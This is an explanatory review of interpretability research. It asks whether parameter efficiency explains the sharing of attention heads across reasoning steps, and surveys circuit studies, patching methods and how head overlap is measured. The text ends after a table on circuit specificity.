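# Does parameter efficiency explain why neural networks reuse components across reasoning steps?

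## Components, circuits and what counts as reuse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers compute. When they trace how a model gets through a reasoning problem, they often find the same small parts active in steps that look quite different, such as choosing a premise, copying it and drawing a conclusion from it. One proposed explanation is parameter efficiency, the idea that a network with a fixed number of parameters does better if one part can fill several roles. To judge that proposal, one needs to know what the parts are, how researchers establish that a part matters to a step, and which kinds of sharing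 need an explanation.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several parallel attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. These heads and blocks are the network's components. Each component reads the vector at a token's position and adds its output to that vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing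 itself, and any later component can read what any earlier one wrote, so the architecture doesn't tie a head to a single recipient or a single job.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another, by means of four weight matrices. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The query matrix W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns the vector at each available position (in a language model, the current one and those before it) into a key. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the head's own dimension d_head, and converts the scores into attention weights A_ij that are positive and sum to one. The value matrix W_V then extracts a shorter vector from each of those positions, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix W_O maps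 the average back to d dimensions:

output at position i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V x_j

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it reads, while its values and outputs determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A head can keep the same copying operation while other components redirect it to different places by changing the contents of the residual stream.

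Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads in the later layers, which the researchers named name movers, produce most of the direct increase in the score of "Mary". At the last token, "to", each name mover forms its query from a residual stream in which earlier heads have already marked John as the repeated name. The query matches the key at "Mary" better than the key at either "John". Over many sentences of this form, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. Their value and output matrices then write a vector at "to" that raises the score of "Mary" as the next word.

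The team also tested what the heads write separately from where they attend. They passed names through a head's value and output matrices, as though the head had attended to each name perfectly, and checked whether the name appeared among the top five predictions. For all three name movers, it appeared more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and earlier heads determine which name that is.

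An MLP block takes the vector at each position separately, projects it into a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the residual stream. The literature on reasoning circuits is mostly about heads, partly because researchers have found MLP blocks harder to interpret. This focus is a limitation, because a model can need its MLP blocks to do a task. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could switch off any single MLP block after the first and the model still completed the sentences well, but it could no longer do the task when they switched off all of them together.

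### What a head costs

Each of a head's four matrices has d × d_head entries. Llama-2 7B, the Meta model in which researchers have examined reuse between reasoning steps most directly, has 32 layers of 32 heads and d = 4,096, as *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists in its appendix. The heads divide the dimensions of a layer among them, so d_head is 4,096 / 32 = 128, and one head costs

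4 × 4,096 × 128 = 2,097,152 parameters,

or about 2.1 million. The model has 1,024 heads, which together account for some 2.1 billion parameters, a little under a third of the total. One head is about 0.03% of the network.

An MLP block has far more parameters than an attention head. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the first LLaMA family, whose design Llama 2 mostly keeps. Its models set the width of the neuron layer at two thirds of 4d and use a gated activation function, which needs three weight matrices instead of the original transformer's two. Each block therefore has 8d² parameters, or roughly 134 million, the same as 64 heads. Any argument about saving parameters has to distinguish heads from MLP blocks, since "one shared component" can mean either.

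The figure of 2.1 million parameters per head also depends on the model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that the larger models in that family use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value matrices, while the 7B model gives every head its own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes eight sets of key and value matrices per layer at every size. The 8B model has 32 heads per layer, so four heads share each set. Dividing the shared parameters equally among them lowers the count to about 1.3 million per head. Engineers imposed this sharing so that the model would generate text faster and use less memory.

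### Circuits, and how researchers find them

A circuit is the subset of components, with their connections, that causes a particular behaviour. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the name that remains. To check this, they switched off the heads outside the circuit and measured how much higher the model still scored "Mary" than "John". The margin was 87% of the original.

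Switching a component off is called ablation. The crude version sets the output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the signal's usual level. The GPT-2 team therefore replaced outputs with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a name belongs in this place. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) also switched to averages in *How to think step-by-step*, because zeroing heads in Llama-2 7B disrupted the whole computation.

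Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with prompts about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the outputs of its components. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", with one component's output replaced by the saved one, and checks whether the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a shift points to a component that handles the identity of the landmark. The method doesn't detect components that handle the language or the type of question, because those are the same in both prompts.

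The direction of a patch determines what the experiment tests. Inserting a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour breaks without the component's normal output. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether that output alone restores the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results. If the behaviour needs both head A and head B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so both heads count as necessary and neither as sufficient. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, so both count as sufficient and neither as necessary.

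In real networks, some heads can take over when others are removed. When Wang's team ablated all three name movers at once, the preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, began copying the name instead. This complicates the study of reuse, because a head may contribute to two reasoning steps but pass a necessity test in only one if a backup replaces it in the other.

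Necessity tests can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating how much a set of components matters to a particular task. Removing any sizeable set of components damages a network, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage done by removing a random set of the same size and make-up. Even then, a component may matter to a task only because it matters to every task. They therefore propose also testing whether the same components recur across examples of a task, and whether removing them hurts that task more than others.

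Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a general limit of ablations in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An ablation supports the claim that a specific intervention changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but it does not establish that the ablated circuit is the only mechanism behind that behaviour.

### Three kinds of reuse

Here, reuse means that the same trained weights contribute causally to more than one step or task. People use the word for three different situations, one of which is easy to explain.

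A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, and its weights differ only between layers. It also uses the same weights at each step as it generates its answer one token at a time. Every head therefore runs at every position and every step, regardless of what it learned in training. Sharing weights this way greatly reduces the number of parameters, and it is a documented choice by the architecture's designers.

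**Across sub-processes of one problem.** Dutta and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about made-up creatures. The model is told that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus, and is asked whether Max is bright. It reasons in writing, and the researchers divided its answer into ten steps. In five the model decides what to do next, in three it copies a statement from the prompt, and in two it infers a new fact from two old ones. They found that the different types of step use heavily overlapping sets of attention heads rather than separate circuits.

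In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the Mary-and-John task with one in which GPT-2 Medium must name the colour of an object from a list. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 heads that the researchers counted as most important, about 78%. They also note that the known GPT-2 small circuit for a third task, comparing numbers, looks fundamentally different, so such overlap is not automatic.

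Reuse across positions differs from reuse across sub-processes. Llama's ten steps come one after another in the text, so the architecture guarantees that each head runs in all ten, but not that its output makes a difference in all ten. The backup name movers, for example, run on every sentence but ordinarily do not do the copying. It is also unsurprising if a head copies one statement in one step and another statement two steps later, because that is one operation at two positions. Reuse needs explaining when a head contributes both to copying and to deciding, or to two tasks with little in common on the surface.

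### Saving as an effect and saving as a cause

Suppose one head in Llama-2 7B serves both copying and inference, and that the network would otherwise have needed two. Sharing then saves 2.1 million parameters, however the sharing came about. The second head can do something else, but the network is no smaller, because the engineers fixed the number of heads at 1,024 before training.

The efficiency explanation also claims that saving parameters caused the sharing. On this account, training arrived at a common head because capacity was scarce, and would have produced more separate heads if capacity had been plentiful. But a shared head could have other causes. Both steps may contain the same operation, or training may have produced a copying head early on and everything learned later built on it. In those cases sharing would still save parameters, but the saving would be a by-product.

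Ablation and patching can show that a head contributes to two steps, but they cannot distinguish between these histories because they intervene on a network that has already been trained. Finding out why training produced such a head requires intervening on training, for instance by varying the number of heads available.

It is easy to confuse the effect of the backup name movers with their cause. Ablations show that they make GPT-2 small robust to the loss of other heads. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads arose because of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen outputs to zero, so that the network had to learn to cope with missing parts. They say that the origin of the heads needs more work. Training a matching network without dropout would test their hypothesis.

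They also note in a footnote that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, and that heads which look redundant on one narrow task may differ over the full range of training text. The same caution applies to sharing, since two steps that look different to a researcher may require the same computation from a head. Li and Subramani mention training pressures towards reusable parts as one of the possible reasons why circuits overlap, but their experiments measure the overlap without testing its cause.

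## Shared attention heads found in reasoning tasks

Dutta and colleagues expected Llama-2 7B to have separate circuits for deciding, copying and inferring, and were surprised to find that they overlapped. Studies of other models and tasks also report shared heads, though sometimes far fewer, and some recent work emphasises specialised heads. How much sharing parameter efficiency would need to explain depends on how these results are reconciled.

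### Ten steps in Llama-2 7B

The puzzles about tumpuses and lempuses come from PrOntoQA, a dataset of logic problems about invented categories. Llama can't have learned anything about tumpuses in training, so it has to rely on the prompt. The researchers chose these puzzles partly to reduce the role of the MLP blocks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge.

The researchers scored each of the model's 1,024 heads for each kind of step. For deciding, they replaced all the heads' outputs with averages, restored one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct word recovered. For inferring, they did much the same at three places in the prompt, but compared the whole distribution of next-word probabilities. The copying score was the attention weight that a head puts on the word to be copied, which is not a causal measure because a head can attend to a word without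 affecting the output. They tested causality afterwards by keeping only the heads that scored as important for one kind of step, replacing the other heads' outputs with averages, and checking whether the model still produced the right word at each of the ten steps.

The heads selected for inferring worked at all ten steps, and fewer were needed than with the heads selected for deciding or copying. The researchers also kept only the heads that belonged to a single kind of step, and concluded that the steps are "not structurally well differentiated" in the model. The table shows how many heads they kept when pruning by the inferring score. Its words come from the puzzle about Max, and its accuracy figures are relative to the full model over many puzzles.

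| Step | Word to produce | Kind | Heads kept (of 1,024) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max | deciding | 549 | 100% |
| 2 | lempus | copying | 470 | 93% |
| 3 | Lempuses | deciding | 407 | 96% |
| 4 | tumpuses | copying | 407 | 100% |
| 5 | Max | deciding | 470 | 99% |
| 6 | tumpus | inferring | 549 | 93% |
| 7 | Tumpuses | deciding | 549 | 94% |
| 8 | bright | copying | 407 | 88% |
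| 9 | Max | deciding | 407 | 95% |
| 10 | bright | inferring | 361 | 91% |

Dutta and colleagues summarise this as more than 90% of the original accuracy with about 400 heads, which is a little generous as an overall figure. The steps used 458 heads on average. Five of the ten used 407 or fewer, and one of those five reached only 88%. The number of heads also varied between steps of the same kind. The first inference needed 549 and the last only 361, perhaps because the question ("True or false: Max is bright") already contains the word that the last inference has to produce.

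The table is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks. Steps with the same cut-off lost exactly the same number of heads, and the cut-offs are nested, which implies that all ten sets come from one ranking. If so, the 361 heads kept at the last step belong to every other set by construction. The experiment shows that a common pool is enough for all ten steps. It doesn't show that each head in the pool matters at each step, and a pool with 35% to 54% of the model's heads leaves plenty of room for heads that matter at only some of them. (Sets this large would also overlap a good deal by chance.)

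Other results in the same paper suggest that heads in the pool specialise to some extent. The researchers translated each head's output into vocabulary words to see which heads write the answer directly. These heads are all in the second half of the model. Some of the strongest recur across steps, but the paper's examples only show this between steps of the same kind. Two copying steps share top heads, as do three deciding steps and the two inferring steps. In the inferring steps, heads collect the answer from text that the model has already written, while the copying steps don't depend on that text.

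The researchers attribute this sharing to finer operations that underlie deciding, copying and inferring. To get from "Max is a lempus" and "lempuses are tumpuses" to "Max is a tumpus", the model has to combine information about the three terms, then search the earlier text for a matching pattern, choose a word and copy it. On this account, an inference includes choosing and copying, so heads that can carry out the inference can carry out the other steps too. The pattern matching resembles the work of induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

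The first ingredient has some independent support. The team trained small classifiers on pairs of the model's internal vectors, and these could tell whether the prompt had linked two creatures, most accurately between layers 10 and 15, so the model does combine information about related terms. But the researchers proposed the finer operations after seeing the overlap, and they didn't show that the shared heads perform the same operation at different steps. They also say backup heads may contribute to the overlap. If their explanation is right, the sharing is less surprising, because a model would need extra heads only if it learned the same operation several times.

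### Four families of heads in a logic problem

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result from a smaller problem. Their prompt gives two rules ("A or B implies C", "D implies E") and three facts ("A is true", "B is false", "D is true"), and asks for the truth value of C. The model has to write a short proof: A is true, A or B implies C, so C is true. The researchers concentrated on the first letter of the proof, because before writing it the model must find the rule that ends in C, look up the facts about A and B, and choose A.

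Their main experiment changed the question from C to E and left the rest of the prompt alone. This changes the relevant rule, the relevant fact and the first letter of the proof. By patching heads between the two versions, the researchers could find the heads that carry the difference. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, they found 13, which they sorted into four families by where the heads attend and how they respond to patching:

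- Four heads locate the rule. At the position of the question's letter, the most important of them puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule.
- Three heads move this information to the last position before the answer.
- Four heads process the facts. The most important one puts around 60% of its attention on the sentence that states the correct fact.
- Two heads decide, by attending to the letter that the model should write.

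To test whether these heads were enough, the team let only the 13 respond to the actual question and froze all other heads at their values for the altered question. The model's preference for the correct letter reached 94% of its normal strength. With no heads free to respond, it was −100%, meaning the model preferred the answer to the altered question just as strongly. Leaving out one family at a time gave −97% without the rule-locating heads, −40% without the movers, 17% without the fact-processing heads and −111% without the deciding heads. So no family could replace another, as one would expect of specialised parts.

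Mistral-7B has the same four families, with 14 heads that together reach 98%. One head in layer 14 is the only one of the 27 heads in the two models that the researchers listed in two families. It locates the rule when it acts at the question's letter and processes facts when it acts at the last position. Mistral-7B's heads share key and value matrices in groups of four, and other heads in a group can mask the effect of changing one, so two of the rule-locating heads stood out only when the researchers patched a whole group at once.

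After writing "A is true", the model has to state the rule, so it must find "A or B implies C" again. Hong and colleagues repeated the patching at this later step and found that both models use their rule-locating and deciding heads a second time. The heads seem to do the same thing in both steps, finding the rule that the question is about and picking out what to write. This is one operation at two positions, like copying two statements in turn, so the reuse needs little explanation.

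In the same paper, the team also trained small transformers from scratch on only a longer version of the problem. They analysed the smallest network to reach 100% accuracy, which has three layers of three heads each and no MLP blocks. Its third-layer heads do one of two jobs, depending on a signal from the second layer. If the question concerns a plain chain of rules such as "D implies E", these heads put over 90% of their attention on the question's letter and pass on an answer that the earlier layers have already worked out. If the chain contains "and" or "or", they put less than 5% there and instead use the rules and facts to complete a partial answer.

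The signal is a direction in the residual stream, positive for plain chains and negative for the others. When the researchers subtracted it on 500 plain-chain problems, the network consistently produced the correct first letter for the other chain in the same prompt. The reverse intervention only partly worked. It moved the third layer's attention to the question's letter, but in more than 90% of cases the network didn't give the plain chain's answer. A likely reason is that the network's vectors didn't contain that answer, since classifiers trained on them could not reliably recover it.

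In the nine-head network, the same weights perform two different operations, while in Gemma-2-9B the operations mostly have separate heads. This contrast is consistent with the efficiency explanation, because a network with nine heads has few to dedicate to a single operation. But the small network also lacks MLP blocks, learned only one task and solves longer problems. It is also more accurate than Gemma-2-9B, which solves about 83% of the "or" problems, and Mistral-7B, which solves about 70%. Any of these differences could affect how operations are divided among heads, and Hong and colleagues did not vary them one at a time.

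### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues compared two whole tasks, the Mary-and-John task and the colour task, rather than steps of one answer, and found an overlap of 25 out of 32 heads. A typical colour prompt gives one worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. The researchers traced both circuits by path patching, a version of activation patching that lets a changed output reach only selected later components. They worked backwards from the answer to the heads that produce it, then to the heads that guide those, and so on.

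Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("John" in one task, "pencil" in the other) and end with mover heads that copy the answer. The heads at both ends are largely the same, but those in the middle differ. In the Mary-and-John task, three inhibition heads make the movers attend less to the repeated name, and a "negative mover" directly lowers that name's score. The colour task relies instead on three heads that pass the movers information about which object the question is about. When the researchers blocked these three from attending to the question, accuracy dropped from 49.6% to 35%, roughly the rate for guessing among three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

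Even without interference, GPT-2 Medium gets the colour task right only about half the time, though it always names one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours, so they don't usefully steer the mover heads. When Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

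That rise is weaker evidence for a shared circuit than it sounds, because the researchers had to know the right answer to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers would help with almost any multiple-choice task. Redirecting that head alone brought accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads, which brought accuracy to 81.5%, is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. The movers then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the Mary-and-John circuit, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

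The experiment therefore shows that the connection between inhibition heads and movers works for colours as well as names, but that GPT-2 Medium does not use it well in the colour task. The inhibition heads normally do slight harm there, since disrupting them improved the model's margin for the correct colour by 1% to 3%. This counts slightly against the efficiency explanation, which suggests that training finds further uses for existing parts. A useful part was available, and the model still got half the answers wrong. However, puzzles about coloured objects may be too rare in ordinary text for training to have strongly favoured this reuse.

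The 78% overlap also comes from a pair of tasks that the researchers chose after noticing that the two seemed to need a similar strategy. For comparison, they traced two less similar tasks in the same model. One is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, the colour circuit contains four and the Mary-and-John circuit three. The other task is to name a country's capital, and four of its 16 components also belong to both of the original circuits. (These fractions use the size of the new circuit as the denominator, while the 78% uses all the heads in either circuit, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.)

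The heads that recur in these less similar tasks mostly have an obvious general use. In the year task, they are induction heads and one mover. In the capitals task, all four are movers, which attend to the country and produce the name of its capital. MLP blocks do much of the remaining computation, though they play almost no part in the original two circuits. Overlap in GPT-2 Medium thus seems to depend on how much the tasks have in common. Scarcity of parameters could still explain why the model has one set of movers rather than several, but the overlap figures alone provide no evidence of this.

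### Studies that emphasise specialised heads

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and looked for heads that distinguish one mental function from another. They built a dataset called CogQA from 570 questions, which OpenAI's GPT-4o split into 3,402 smaller ones. Each smaller question has one of eight labels, such as retrieval (finding information in the prompt), knowledge recall (drawing on what the model learned in training), calculation or inference. Human annotators checked the labels. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the label from the outputs of a model's attention heads, and ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the prediction.

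In all six models tested, a small share of the heads was responsible for most of each function, but how concentrated a function looks depends on the cut-off. By one threshold, inference in Llama-3.1-8B used the smallest share of heads of any function, at 3.4%. When the researchers instead cut each function's ranking of heads where the curve bends, inference had 139 heads, or 14% of the model's total, compared with 59 for calculation.

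The team also suppressed the selected heads and measured how many answers stayed close to the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads left only 8% of retrieval answers intact, against 85% for the same number of random heads. That shows that the heads matter for retrieval, but specialisation requires in addition that they matter less for other functions. For retrieval and recall, Ma and colleagues made this cross-check in two models:

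| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval answers intact | Recall answers intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 85% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | retrieval | 8% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | recall | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 75% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieval | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | recall | 71% | 30% |

In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the recall heads has little effect on retrieval, and suppressing the retrieval heads has little effect on recall. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the recall heads leaves retrieval mostly intact, but suppressing the retrieval heads damages recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads does. A second measure, which scores the similarity of the answers instead of counting those left intact, shows more damage to recall when the recall heads are suppressed. Even so, the Llama results suggest that recall depends on some of the heads that the classifier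 assigned to retrieval.

The selection method favours specialised heads. A head that does exactly the same thing in all eight functions doesn't help a classifier tell them apart, so it will tend to rank low however much the model depends on it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their framework treats each head as having one function when in practice a head may have several. Their results are good evidence that heads with a preferred function exist, but don't show how many general-purpose heads exist alongside them.

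*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the ten-step experiment. The researchers gave five models problems with a list of rules and facts. The models had to write out a chain of deductions in a fixed format, stating the premises and rule used at each step. The researchers first found that the models' uncertainty was concentrated in three decisions: which premise to select, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. They then built pairs of prompts that differed in one relevant detail, such as a single fact, and patched attention heads at the position just before the decision.

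For each decision, 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3%, accounted for most of the effect. Across the models, patching about the same share of heads restored nearly all of the difference between the two prompts for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60% to 85% for stopping. The heads that first read the facts and rules are in earlier layers. Patching the most important of these mostly restored less of the difference, which suggests that many heads carry the same information.

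The 3% applies to each decision separately, and the sets of heads partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has as many heads as Llama-2 7B, a head in layer 17 helps to select both premises and rules, and two heads in layer 10 read both the content of rules and the premise that the model has just chosen. Nguyen and colleagues describe many of the heads as polysemantic, meaning that each carries out several sub-tasks. The paper therefore reports reuse between reasoning steps, although it could also be cited for sparse, specialised circuits.

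The researchers also switched off the leading heads for all three decisions at once, again about 3% of the total. The share of correct deductions on their synthetic problems fell almost to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers did far less damage. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, though less, so the heads aren't used only for deduction. The researchers note that some of the damage may come from the way they switched heads off, which was to set their outputs to zero.

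With the heads that choose premises and rules switched off, Microsoft's phi-4 drew wrong conclusions but kept to the required format, and it still copied each new conclusion correctly into its running list of known facts. At least some copying therefore worked without those heads. This is a worked example from one model rather than a measured rate, but it is some evidence against the idea that copying and deciding always rely on the same heads.

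### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the gap between 400 heads that serve every step and 30 heads for a single decision comes from what the experiments disturb. Dutta and colleagues replaced the outputs of the removed heads with averages over other puzzles, which erases nearly everything specific to the current puzzle. The remaining heads then had to supply the names, the rules, their order and the format of the answer. Nguyen and colleagues changed one detail of the prompt, so their patching picked up only the heads that carry that change. Hong and colleagues did the same with the question, which helps explain why 13 heads could be enough for Gemma-2-9B.

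Both descriptions could hold in a single model. A step might need several hundred heads to run, most of them useful for every step, while a few dozen determine which rule the model applies. Steps would then share many of their general-purpose heads but only a modest number of the heads that determine a particular choice. The GPT-2 Medium circuits have a similar structure, in which the tasks share heads that detect repetition and heads that copy, but use different heads in between for the part where the tasks differ.

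The studies disagree on whether one kind of step can fail while another survives. The ten-step experiment suggests that the steps fail together, whereas the phi-4 example and the Qwen3-8B figures suggest that functions can fail separately. To settle this, someone would have to remove the heads for each step in turn and measure the damage to every other step, using one model and one criterion for choosing heads. None of the five teams did this, and their models, tasks and criteria all differ, so any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

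None of these studies tested why heads are shared. Dutta and colleagues suggest that the shared heads perform finer operations common to all the steps, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that they act as general building blocks for many tasks. Both proposals concern what the heads do, and either could be true whether or not scarce parameters cause the sharing. Hong and colleagues came closest to a test because they trained their own networks in several sizes. But they compared the sizes only by accuracy and examined the mechanism of just one, so their results can't show whether a network with more heads would have shared them less.

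## How overlap is measured and how much of it is an artefact

Researchers have reported that two tasks share 25 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and that a pool of about 400 heads is used for every step in Llama-2 7B. Both findings depend on how the researchers scored the heads, where they cut off the ranking and what they compared the result with. Different choices can make the overlap in the same network look large or small. Some of the reported sharing may therefore be an artefact of how it was measured.

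### From scores to sets

To measure overlap, researchers first give every component a score for each task. Activation patching gives the most direct score, but it takes a separate run of the model for each part tested, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a faster estimate called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes as a component's output changes. For a component c,

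score(c) = (output of c on the corrupted prompt − output of c on the clean prompt) · average gradient

The average covers gradients at five points on the line between the two prompts' token vectors. A single gradient can be close to zero even when replacing the output would change the answer, and averaging reduces that risk.

The researchers then rank the components and keep the highest. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of their patching. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, instead kept the smallest set of connections that preserved 85% of the model's performance on a task. Two tasks give two sets, A and B. The usual measure of their overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either:

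J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the two GPT-2 Medium tasks, the overlap index is 25/32, or 0.78. The index runs from 0 to 1, but sets of unequal size can't reach 1. In the 2025 study, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for the colour task contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, their index would have been only 0.24.

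Tied scores can affect measured overlap as much as the cut-off does. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary network with those of a network with 75% of its weights held at zero during training. When they took the ten highest-scoring heads from each, the Jaccard index was 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the selection rule broke ties by the heads' order in the network, which favours the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. They compared two networks, but breaking ties by order can also inflate the overlap between two tasks.

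### What chance predicts

Two random sets of sizes a and b, drawn from N components, share a × b / N components on average. Two random sets of 400 heads from the 1,024 in Llama-2 7B would therefore share about 156, giving a Jaccard index of 0.24. If two reasoning steps each needed 400 heads and shared 156, the overlap would need no explanation beyond chance.

The overlap in GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, is far larger than chance would produce. Merullo and colleagues say the two circuits differ by a swap of four heads for three, which implies sets of 29 and 28 heads with 25 in common. If sets of those sizes were drawn at random from the model's 384 heads, they would share about two heads on average, for an index of 0.04. The standard deviation would be about 1.3 heads, based on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement.

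The size of the index alone doesn't show whether overlap exceeds chance. Sheng and Fu also extracted a circuit twice from one network and compared groups of connections. The index was 0.78 to 0.80, similar to the GPT-2 Medium figure, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

These calculations assume that every component is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is unrealistic. For example, heads that write the answer tend to be in later layers. If two sets of 400 heads were both drawn from the 512 heads in the second half of Llama-2 7B, they would share about 312 by chance. The overlap in GPT-2 Medium is still well above chance after this correction, because confining both circuits to half the layers raises the expected overlap only from two heads to four.

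*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the heads involved when a model agrees with a user's false belief with the heads that respond to false statements in general. For each set, Pandey selected a number of top heads equal to the square root of the model's total, so chance predicts about one shared head in any model. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. To correct for depth, Pandey also compared the overlaps with random ones that kept the number of selected heads in each layer fixed. The overlaps remained highly significant in all eight models tested this way.

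Pandey also found that unrelated control tasks, about sentiment and topic, overlapped 4 to 7 times as much as chance predicts. The 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B are 12 times the chance level, but only about two to three times the level for control tasks. Comparison with random sets is therefore too weak a test of whether two particular tasks have something in common. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 46 tasks and six models, instead compares the neurons shared by tasks within a cognitive domain with those shared across domains, and then shuffles the domain labels 10,000 times. Neurons that every task needs raise the overlap within and across domains alike, so they can't produce a difference between the two.

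Component type can distort the comparison even more than depth. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani found that about 20 to 24 of the components in a 24-component EAP-IG circuit are MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 22 blocks and 2 heads, a chance estimate that ignores component type predicts an overlap of 2.5 components and an index of 0.05. But the circuits must share at least 18 of the 26 blocks, so the index can't fall below 0.60. Drawing 22 blocks and 2 heads at random for each circuit gives an average index of 0.63. Li and Subramani report indices from 0.62 to 1.00 for pairs of tasks in the two Gemma models, and the lower end of that range is no higher than such random draws would produce.

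### Specificity across six tasks

Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering easy and hard science questions. They used two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They extracted each circuit twice, once with EAP-IG and once with relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies an output difference by a gradient but computes the gradient by different rules.

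A circuit's specificity to its task is measured as the drop in task accuracy from ablating that circuit, minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five. The analysis was repeated with individual MLP neurons as the units. The table gives this gap in percentage points for two kinds of ablation. It also shows consistency, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, as the median over models and tasks.

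| Units | Method | Gap, outputs set to zero | Gap, outputs set to averages | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

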